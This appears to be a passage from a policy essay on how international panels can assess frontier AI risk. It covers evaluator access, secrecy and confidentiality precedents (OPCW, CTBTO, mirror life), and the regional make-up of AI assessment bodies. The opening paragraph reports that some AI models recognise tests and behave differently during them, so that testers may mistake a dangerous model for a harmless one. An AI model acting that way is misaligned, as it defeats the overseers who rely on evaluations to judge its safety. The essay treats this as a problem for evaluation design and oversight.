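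Outside testers usually get "black-box" access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access would also let them examine the calculations inside the model. This matters because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, so a tester who sees only the answers could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. A tester with white-box access could look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity, although this method can go wrong too.

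*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that black-box tests miss risks. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one that its developer does not let others download. According to the paper, these methods would probably take more than twenty working days. Developers often allow evaluators much less time.

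Even black-box testing can be difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes developers who strictly limit the rate of questions, update a model halfway through a test, or switch users to a weaker version without telling them when the servers are busy. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe a model without permission may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. It also cites evidence that few evaluators come from the Global South.

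Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Wider access could make a model easier to steal, and some test results could help an attacker. But a company can give the same reasons for hiding an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

### How climate modellers share their results

Climate modelling is concentrated too. Running a global climate model takes a supercomputer and a large team, and most of the few dozen centres that do it are in rich countries. Yet scientists elsewhere regularly study the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme started in 1995.

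The centres that take part in CMIP all run the same core experiments. In one, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air suddenly quadruples. In another, it rises by 1 per cent a year. A third simulates the climate since 1850, so that scientists can compare the results with real measurements. The centres save their figures for temperature, rainfall, wind and many other variables in a common format and put them on a shared network of servers.

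A hydrologist in Ghana can therefore download rainfall from twenty models, compare it with local rain gauges and publish a paper on which models get the West African monsoon wrong. IPCC authors can then assess that paper alongside the modellers' own papers. The hydrologist is still at some disadvantage, because the archive is too large to use easily over a slow connection and only the modelling centres can correct their models.

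Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, partly because companies own the models. Public money pays for most climate models, and the centres that build them gain prestige when other scientists use their results. An AI company has to earn money from its model. If it published millions of the model's answers, a rival could use them to train its own model, and customers might discover faults in the original.

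Some obstacles to assessing frontier AI would remain even if governments owned the models. A climate simulation leaves a fixed record, which scientists can use years later to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it ran. A language model's answers depend on the questions, so an archive of old answers may reveal little about how it would respond to new questions. Published tests also become less useful because later models may have memorised the answers during training, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. A government that owned a frontier model might also keep it secret for military reasons.

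The closest equivalent to CMIP would probably be a common set of tests for every developer's models. An independent body could hold the questions, run the tests before each release and publish the results in a standard form. It would need reliable access to unreleased models, which even the British government lacked in 2026.

### Who had access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations got access first, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June the company began adding about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. Most of them supplied critical infrastructure, and all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* did not name the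 countries, so readers could not tell whether any were poor.

These organisations were defending their own systems and had no duty to assess the model for anyone else. A power company that uses Mythos to search its software will learn something about what the model can do, but may never publish it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, did test the model and publish results. It tests how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These results gave researchers everywhere evidence about Mythos that did not come from Anthropic.

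Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. It switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

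*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that after the shutdown, two American companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, could still use the older Preview, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

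In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the British institute had, for the first time, been unable to test Anthropic's next model before release, although similar American organisations had tested it. According to Anthropic, the outside testers of the new models included METR, a private American nonprofit. The company therefore gave METR access that it did not give to an experienced agency of a close American ally.

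Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By 11 October it had reversed its position (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

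*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. But Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so the institute had already been waiting for more than three weeks when news of the White House's request broke. The institute has no legal power to demand a model. It was testing Anthropic's models again by November, when the system card for Mythos 5.2 included a section on the institute's work. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, most of which probably have less influence over American companies than Britain's does.

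As of late November, only organisations that had applied and been vetted could use Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders who test Fable can learn a great deal about the model, but not everything it could do for an attacker who got around the safeguards.

Being American or British is therefore not enough to get access. A computer scientist in Leeds or Ohio has to persuade the company, just as one in Kampala does. But in June a foreign passport was enough to exclude people. Testing is also expensive. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) it produces, so a thousand tests that each produced a million tokens would cost $40,000, which many university departments could not afford.

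### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models give outsiders much more freedom. Researchers can examine their inner workings, run as many tests as their computers can handle, and publish the results without asking the developer. Nobody can take back a copy that researchers have downloaded. The British institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use.

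These models are close behind the frontier. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A team in Nairobi with suitable computers could therefore study abilities that were recently at the frontier.

A delay of a few months matters little for research on persistent problems, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, but it matters much more if a new closed model suddenly becomes able to do something dangerous. Findings about one model may also not apply to another that was trained differently. Attackers can download open-weight models too, and then remove their safeguards.

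In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like an employee's, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, recommends giving embedded evaluators the same access as the company's own risk staff, under terms agreed in advance to protect the evaluators' independence.

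Embedded evaluators could learn far more than someone who sends questions from outside, but there would be few of them, and a company would still control the terms. Anthropic announced that it would work with the consultancy Accenture, which had been in the process of buying Dragos, an early user of Mythos. An evaluator with a business interest in access to a company's models is not fully independent of that company, though this does not prove that Accenture would be lenient.

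### Should insiders lead the assessment?

One argument for letting the few people with inside knowledge of frontier AI run the assessment is that they know about unpublished results and can recognise a bad test. Suppose an outside team reports that a model fails most chemistry questions. An engineer who has run such models might suspect that the team had unknowingly tested a weaker version because the servers were busy, while a panel of economists and lawyers would probably accept the score.

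Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that including more groups makes an assessment slower, and that relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies. They recommended two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering many subjects and involving governments closely. Independent scientists would lead the other, which would appear annually and cover only the risks of advanced AI.

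This is a good argument for technical expertise, but not for putting company employees in charge. Pouget and colleagues themselves warned that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect what companies chose to share. They also wanted their technical report to involve more of the world than the first International AI Safety Report, which was then being prepared with only a few dozen countries, most of them rich.

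Such conflicts have already occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had done. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a substantially different version. Outside testers also often get much lower scores than developers report.

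These cases concern how capable a model is, where companies usually want high scores. They do not show that any company has hidden a danger, but a company may benefit from a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon.

Insiders sometimes publish bad news about their own models. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A panel should credit the company for this, but the public learned of the change because Anthropic chose to announce it, and a less candid company could have kept quiet.

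Outside evaluators can lose their independence as well. If they need a company's permission to test its next model, they have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. They may also gradually adopt the developers' view of which dangers deserve attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists several remedies, including pooled funding, a regulator that rotates evaluators between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Members of assessment panels, including the UN AI Panel, can also have conflicts of interest.

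If an AI panel barred everyone with ties to a frontier company, it would have too few people who understand the models, since many people who have trained one have worked for such a company. The panel could probably do better by dividing the work as the IPCC does. Climate modellers help write the IPCC's chapters on temperature and rainfall, but they do not decide what a drought would mean for farmers in Kenya. An AI panel could rely on technical specialists for its chapters on what models can do, and bring in many other kinds of expert to judge the consequences.

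Even the technical chapters need some authors with no stake in the companies. These authors can come from any region if they have the training. Recruiting from more countries would not by itself provide access to closed models, so the panel would have to negotiate access for all its authors or work from published results. A former OpenAI engineer could explain why a test might have given the wrong answer, and authors with no ties to the company would decide how much to trust the result.

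## How can a broad panel work when some of the evidence is secret?

An IPCC author who doubts a colleague's source can usually ask to read it, and reviewers can see even unpublished sources. An assessment of catastrophic risk can't always allow this, because some of the best evidence belongs to people who won't publish it and may also be unwilling to share it with a large international panel.

### Three reasons for secrecy

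Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, for example by helping someone cause harm. A method for making a virus more contagious would be an information hazard no matter who discovered it.

Other evidence is secret because a state has classified it. Governments don't publish which cities their missiles would hit, so the UN's panel on nuclear war has to assume the targets. Companies also have evidence they haven't released, such as the results of some AI safety tests.

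| Why the evidence is secret | What could help a panel |
|---|---|
| It could help someone cause harm | Publish the conclusion, and show the detail only to the few people who need it to check the conclusion |
| A state has classified it | Declassify part of it, clear some members to read it, or collect independent evidence |
| A company owns it | Sign confidentiality contracts, or pass a law that requires disclosure |

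A remedy that works for one kind of secret may be useless for another. A confidentiality agreement can protect a company's commercial secrets because the company can sue a panel member who breaks it, but a lawsuit can't make a dangerous method secret again. A government can safely declassify an old report that is merely embarrassing, but a recipe for a weapon would still be dangerous. Some evidence is also secret for more than one reason. If a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the results may be both commercially valuable and hazardous. A panel should therefore examine why each item is secret, because an owner who fears embarrassment may cite safety instead.

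Secrecy can also make an assessment less accurate. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. A journal let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. This made the toxin harder to copy, but it also prevented most other laboratories from checking the claim or working on a treatment. A few laboratories did receive samples, and their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

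In other cases openness has done harm. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme, so even a general warning can give someone a dangerous idea. But openness can also help. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. The news encouraged work on drugs against smallpox, a related virus, because it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

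### Does a larger group leak more?

Suppose n people know a secret, and each independently discloses it with probability p. The probability that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one discloses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know the secret | Chance of disclosure if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 4% | 33% | 87% |
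| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret, which is a strong argument for keeping some groups small. A government that would trust ten people with the details of a dangerous virus could reasonably refuse to trust a hundred. The risk also grows with time. If each person has the same independent chance of disclosing the secret in a given year, ten people who hold it for ten years are as likely to leak it as a hundred people who hold it for one.

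But n is the number of people who know the secret detail, not everyone on the panel. If four members of a forty-member panel examine a secret document and the others see only their conclusions, the chance of disclosure at p = 1 per cent is about 4 per cent, the same as for a panel of four. The other thirty-six members could come from anywhere without raising that risk.

The added risk of telling a panel a secret also depends on how many people already know it. Suppose a thousand employees of a company know something, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one of them will is 63 per cent. Telling forty equally discreet panel members would raise this to 65 per cent. A company that has already told a thousand people therefore can't object very strongly to telling a few more, unless it has reason to think they are much less careful.

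The table also shows that a hundred people with p at 0.1 per cent are about as safe as ten people with p at 1 per cent. Training, secure computers and a ban on taking copies could therefore achieve as much as shrinking the group. But the formula assumes that people disclose independently, and a hacker who broke into a shared server could steal the secret whether ten people or a hundred had passwords.

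Nationality is not in the formula, and it is a poor guide to whether someone will keep a secret. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold American secrets to Moscow for years, were American citizens whom the government had vetted. A government might argue that p is higher for people from rival states, because those states' security services could threaten their families. This is a reasonable worry about some individuals.

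### When one person can decide for everyone

People may also disclose a secret deliberately because they think it is right. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when several well-meaning people could each take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten scientists know a dangerous finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Nine judge this correctly and stay silent, but the tenth underestimates the harm and publishes. Whether the finding is published depends on the most optimistic person in the group, so larger groups make this mistake more often.

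The calculation is the same as for leaks, except that p is now the chance that any one person misjudges the action. In one example, publication has a true value of −1, and people's estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one person thinks so is 58 per cent in a group of five and 82 per cent in a group of ten.

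Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes cause the opposite problem. If publishing a warning has a true value of +1, each person has the same 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. When any of ten members can block publication, the chance that at least one will is 82 per cent, and on a panel of forty it is almost certain. A broad panel could therefore release dangerous details too easily if any member can publish alone, or suppress useful warnings too often if any member can veto publication.

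A vote greatly reduces both risks. If the five people in the first example agreed beforehand to accept the majority's decision, they would wrongly publish only about 3 per cent of the time. People who can't consult one another can compensate by being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad ideas are equally common in their model, each member of a pair should act only if they put an idea's value above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if they put it above 1.

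They leave open who should get a vote. One option is to give votes only to those able to act, but this would exclude anyone who had decided against developing a dangerous technology and include those who went ahead. Another is to include everyone the decision would affect. So the curse is an argument against letting many people act alone, but it does not imply that only a few should decide.

The strongest historical objection concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Many people now think he was right. *The Unilateralist's Curse* grants that mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, but suggests that people may remember the successes better than the failures. It also suggests that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. *The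 Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* puts more weight on the historical record and defends unilateral action. The type of secret probably matters. The public can correct a government's mistakes once a leak reveals them, but it may have no use for a leaked method of making a virus deadlier.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and has handled secret material since 1997. Members must declare certain chemical plants and let inspectors visit them. Companies feared losing trade secrets and armies feared losing military secrets, so the OPCW's founding treaty has an annex on confidentiality.

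A state can mark the information it supplies as confidential, and the OPCW handles it at one of three levels of classification. Staff see only what they need for their work, and sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If one state suspects another of breaking the treaty, it can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is obeying the treaty. If a state believes someone has leaked its secrets, a commission with members from every region can help settle the dispute.

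The arrangement had a difficult test in 2018, when attackers used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW collected samples, sent them to laboratories it had approved, and then published a short summary confirming Britain's identification of the poison without naming the chemical. The name and structure appeared only in the full report, which went to every member state, including Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack. This was a form of tiered access, in which everyone sees the general findings but only vetted people see sensitive detail. In this case, the governments of small and poor member states could see the detail too.

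The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board, which looks more like an assessment panel. Member states nominate candidates, and the Director-General appoints 25 to serve in a personal capacity. In a report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the board said it had too little information to comment on the existence of Novichoks, the family of nerve agents later used in Salisbury.

Some governments knew much more. German newspapers reported in 2018 that Germany's intelligence service had obtained a sample in the 1990s and that several of its allies had learned about the agent. A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had described the programme in a book in 2008, and according to a leaked cable from the following year, the US government told its diplomats to avoid discussing it. The governments may have had a good reason for secrecy, since publicity could have encouraged other countries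 to make the agents. But the board could not assess a danger that member states were keeping from it, even with 25 well-chosen scientists from different regions. The OPCW's members added Novichoks to the treaty's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals only in 2019, after the attack.

An AI panel could fairly easily copy the OPCW's secrecy agreements and classification levels, but the treaty that forces governments to supply the information would be much harder to copy. No comparable treaty obliges governments or companies to show an international panel what they know about frontier AI.

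### Listening for nuclear tests

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) avoids much of this difficulty by collecting its own evidence. The treaty is not yet in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway, and more than 300 of its 337 planned stations and laboratories around the world are ready.

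Some stations measure vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, where computers and analysts look for unusual events. All the states that have signed the treaty can receive both the raw data and the analysis. The organisation leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

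The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) lets a small country check a powerful one's accusation without access to its spy satellite data. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network can miss a very small explosion, so this did not prove the accusation false, but it gave other governments some evidence that did not come from the United States or China.

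The data are only useful to countries with people who can interpret them. The CTBTO trains analysts and supplies equipment to poorer members. Researchers outside government can also apply to use archived data under a confidentiality agreement. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, some scientists complained that governments had access to measurements of the radioactive plume and the public did not. A host country can also cut off data from its stations. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile-testing site, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data.

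The CTBTO can share so much partly because its data are fairly safe. Nobody can learn to build a bomb from the tremor it causes. Sending almost every government test results that show how an AI system could help someone make a weapon would be much more dangerous. Training a frontier model also produces no comparable signal for outsiders to detect. Common tests of every developer's models would be the closest equivalent, but only if the developers cooperated. The CTBTO is a better model for handling evidence that is safe to share, where a panel should give everyone the measurements and let them draw their own conclusions.

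### The warning about mirror life

Sometimes it is safer to discuss a severe danger openly. In December 2024, *Science* published a warning about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms.

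Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, concluded that a mirror bacterium might evade human, animal and plant immune systems, as well as many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out that it would invade many ecosystems and cause widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

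The 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists, and specialists in plants and biosecurity. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists the nine countries where they worked: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes no African country and only one Latin American country, Brazil. WHO stresses that low- and middle-income countries need to join the discussion, because mirror bacteria could harm them disproportionately.

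In a technical report of about 300 pages, the scientists explained why they published. Well-meaning researchers were already moving towards mirror life and were unlikely to stop if nobody told them about the danger. Building it would take many skilled people and a large budget, so the warning gave very little help to anyone who wanted to cause harm soon. If the scientists had discovered something that one person could use to cause harm the following week, the same reasoning would have favoured keeping it secret.

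Publication let others challenge the analysis. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop where specialists disagreed about how the immune system would respond to mirror organisms and whether such organisms could survive in nature. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing, and another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. A nonprofit whose advisory committee consisted of eleven of the *Science* authors had requested the workshop. The people who had raised the alarm were therefore helping to organise the discussion of whether they were right, although inviting sceptics was a good way to deal with this.

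The discussion also spread beyond the original authors. The UK Government's *Mirror life* summarises an expert meeting in January 2025, where participants stressed the difference between useful mirror molecules and organisms that could reproduce. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that people at a biotechnology conference that year signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. The board's brief, *Mirror Life*, proposed a global forum to agree on limits that researchers should not cross.

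People agree more that governments should act on mirror life than on what they should do. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where 80 per cent of participants said governments should already be considering regulation. Only 27 per cent wanted to ban research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 per cent opposed a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. In November 2026, Glickstein was still explaining the basic facts to officials in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which said scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

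Two years of open discussion about mirror life have produced broad concern, useful disagreement and several proposals. An assessment panel could handle other dangers in the same order. A small group with varied expertise would first consider whether publishing its concerns could help someone cause harm. If the risk was low enough, it would publish them so that scientists everywhere could look for mistakes. This first group should include people from more regions than the mirror life group did, because it decides whether anyone else can take part.

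### Vetting people who use biological data and AI tools

The owner of sensitive information can share it selectively, after checking who wants it and why. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues suggested verifying users' identities in biology, and newer proposals would do this more systematically. In February 2026, a group that included Jaspreet Pannu, one of the mirror life authors, proposed "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open, but users would have to pass checks to get the small part that could make AI models more dangerous, with stricter checks for riskier data.

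NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed "managed access" to AI tools for biology. Developers would check users more carefully for tools that could do more harm. A program that predicts the shape of common proteins might need no checks, while one that could redesign viruses might be available only to known researchers. Some developers have instead removed dangerous material before training. The Arc Institute in California left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that anyone can download. But if leaving out that data turns out not to be enough, the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

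The main difficulty is deciding whom to trust. If the owner of a database asks for a university address and references from well-known scientists, a researcher at Stanford will pass more easily than an equally careful one at a small institute in Burkina Faso. Access can also depend only on the country where an institution is located. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases, many of which contain people's genetic information. The US government had security reasons for this, but the rule applied to children's hospitals as well as military laboratories.

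Influenza research offers a more encouraging precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, which opened a database the following year, asks scientists to identify themselves and to credit those who supply genetic sequences. Many countries that distrusted fully public databases have shared data through it. But some researchers say GISAID suspended their access without a clear explanation. A fair system would publish its criteria for access, set a deadline for decisions and let people appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Respected institutions in each region could also vouch for scientists whom a company in California does not know.

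An assessment panel could limit access to dangerous tools or data to a few of its members. For example, five members from different regions could examine the evidence in a secure room without taking copies. They would tell the others how strongly it supported a conclusion, and a second small group could check their judgement. The owner of the evidence would still have to agree. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so a group cleared to see American intelligence could easily end up entirely American.

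### Who gets to define the threat?

If only a few governments and companies can see the evidence, they can largely decide what everyone else worries about. A country could exaggerate a rival's AI programme to justify its own, or classify evidence that its own programme was unsafe. Even honest officials may overlook dangers that matter more in other countries. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on how bird flu might begin to spread between mammals. One came from a laboratory in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government also tried to control that paper's release. Most of the people the virus had killed lived in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where health officials had particular reason to know which changes in the virus to look for. Both papers appeared in 2012, after further discussions involving the World Health Organization.

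The Iraq war is a clear warning against trusting secret evidence. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials said Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction and had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Other governments could not examine most of the intelligence. When the International Atomic Energy Agency obtained the documents about a supposed uranium deal with Niger, its experts established within a few weeks that the documents were forged. They had access to only a small part of the evidence, but they found a mistake or a deception that the American and British governments had failed to acknowledge. No stockpiles of the weapons were found after the invasion.

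But secret evidence can also be right. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Several European governments wrongly doubted this, partly because they remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq. A panel that ignored everything it could not publish would have made the same mistake. The UN AI Panel avoids some of this difficulty because its mandate excludes military matters, but a model that anyone can use to write computer code may still interest an intelligence agency.

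Defenders of secrecy are therefore right that a panel can't always show its readers everything. Their case is weaker for letting only experts from the countries holding the secrets judge them, since those experts may share their governments' assumptions and depend on them for clearance. Adding foreign experts would not remove every bias, because some would come from rival states with their own reasons to exaggerate or deny a danger. But on a panel with members from several countries, a false claim would have to convince more people who had no interest in believing it.

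Readers should also be able to tell how much of a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. Suppose published tests suggest that a type of AI system poses a moderate risk, and secret tests suggest that the risk is high. The panel could give both judgements, explain in general terms why it withheld the secret tests, and name the members who examined them. A minister in Ghana could then decide how far to trust those members, and would at least know that the published tests suggested a moderate risk.

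## What happened when AI assessments drew members from every region?

Two groups of experts now assess AI for the world's governments, and both recruited people from every inhabited continent. A mostly British and American team writes the International AI Safety Report, and experts from about thirty countries comment on it. The UN AI Panel's forty members write the panel's report themselves.

### Advisers and writers

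*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the Safety Report, came out in February 2026 and describes two separate groups. One is an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative. The United States is not on the list, although American companies build most of the leading models. The nominees gave "technical feedback only". They also promote the findings in their own countries, according to a British government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so part of their job is to win trust.

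The other group writes the report and has 33 members besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts. The nominees, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report.

A nominee from Kenya therefore has about as much power as an IPCC reviewer, who can object to a sentence but can't rewrite it. Reviewers also came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company.

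The table counts the Safety Report's nominees by the country that chose them, its writers by the location of their institution, and the UN panel's members by nationality, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Region | Countries that nominated Safety Report advisers | Safety Report writers | UN AI Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Asia, including the Middle East and Türkiye | 11 | 1 | 12 |
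| Europe, including Russia | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| United States and Canada | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Oceania | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Location unclear | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 33 | 40 |

The Global South accounts for 14 of the 29 nominating countries and 21 of the 40 members of the UN panel, but only one identifiable writer of the Safety Report, who works for Concordia AI in Beijing. The Global South here means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Türkiye, and all of Asia except Japan, South Korea and Israel. Eleven of the writers work at British institutions and eleven at American ones. The senior advisers are a little more varied, with four of the 24 working in Brazil, Chile or China.

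The Safety Report's organisers could defend this arrangement by pointing out that a small team of specialists can review a fast-moving technical literature in a year, and that people who disagree with the draft get a chance to say so. But a reviewer mostly reacts to what the writers have chosen to cover. If nobody on the writing team thinks of a danger, a nominee has to notice the gap and then persuade the team to fill it.

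### Choosing the UN's forty

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus in August 2025. According to the UN AI Panel's *FAQ*, an open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 candidates based on expertise, range of disciplines, and balance between regions, sexes, and developed and developing countries. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regions, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and no more than one from any other country.

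About one applicant in 65 got a seat, whereas the IPCC appointed more than one in six of its nominees for the seventh assessment. With so many applicants, Guterres probably did not have to accept weak candidates to balance the regions, but the UN has not published the qualifications of those he turned down.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all forty members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach and objected to a UN role in governing AI. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on it, because members do not represent their governments. Guterres said the panel would let every country take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

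Nationality is also a poor guide to where the members work. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia come from different UN regions, but both teach at Princeton. The limit of two people per nationality does not stop many members from working in the same country.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both assessments. The panel must publish a report every year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all countries. It can also publish shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects of its choice. The Assembly limited it to non-military matters, so it can't assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command,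 which both matter a great deal to people worried about human survival.

### How much say should governments have?

Countries argued about the panel's design before they created it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance and to limit the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for money and mandates, to administrative support.

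In the 1980s, American agencies pressed for an intergovernmental body to assess climate change. By 2025, most of the governments asking for more control were from poorer countries.

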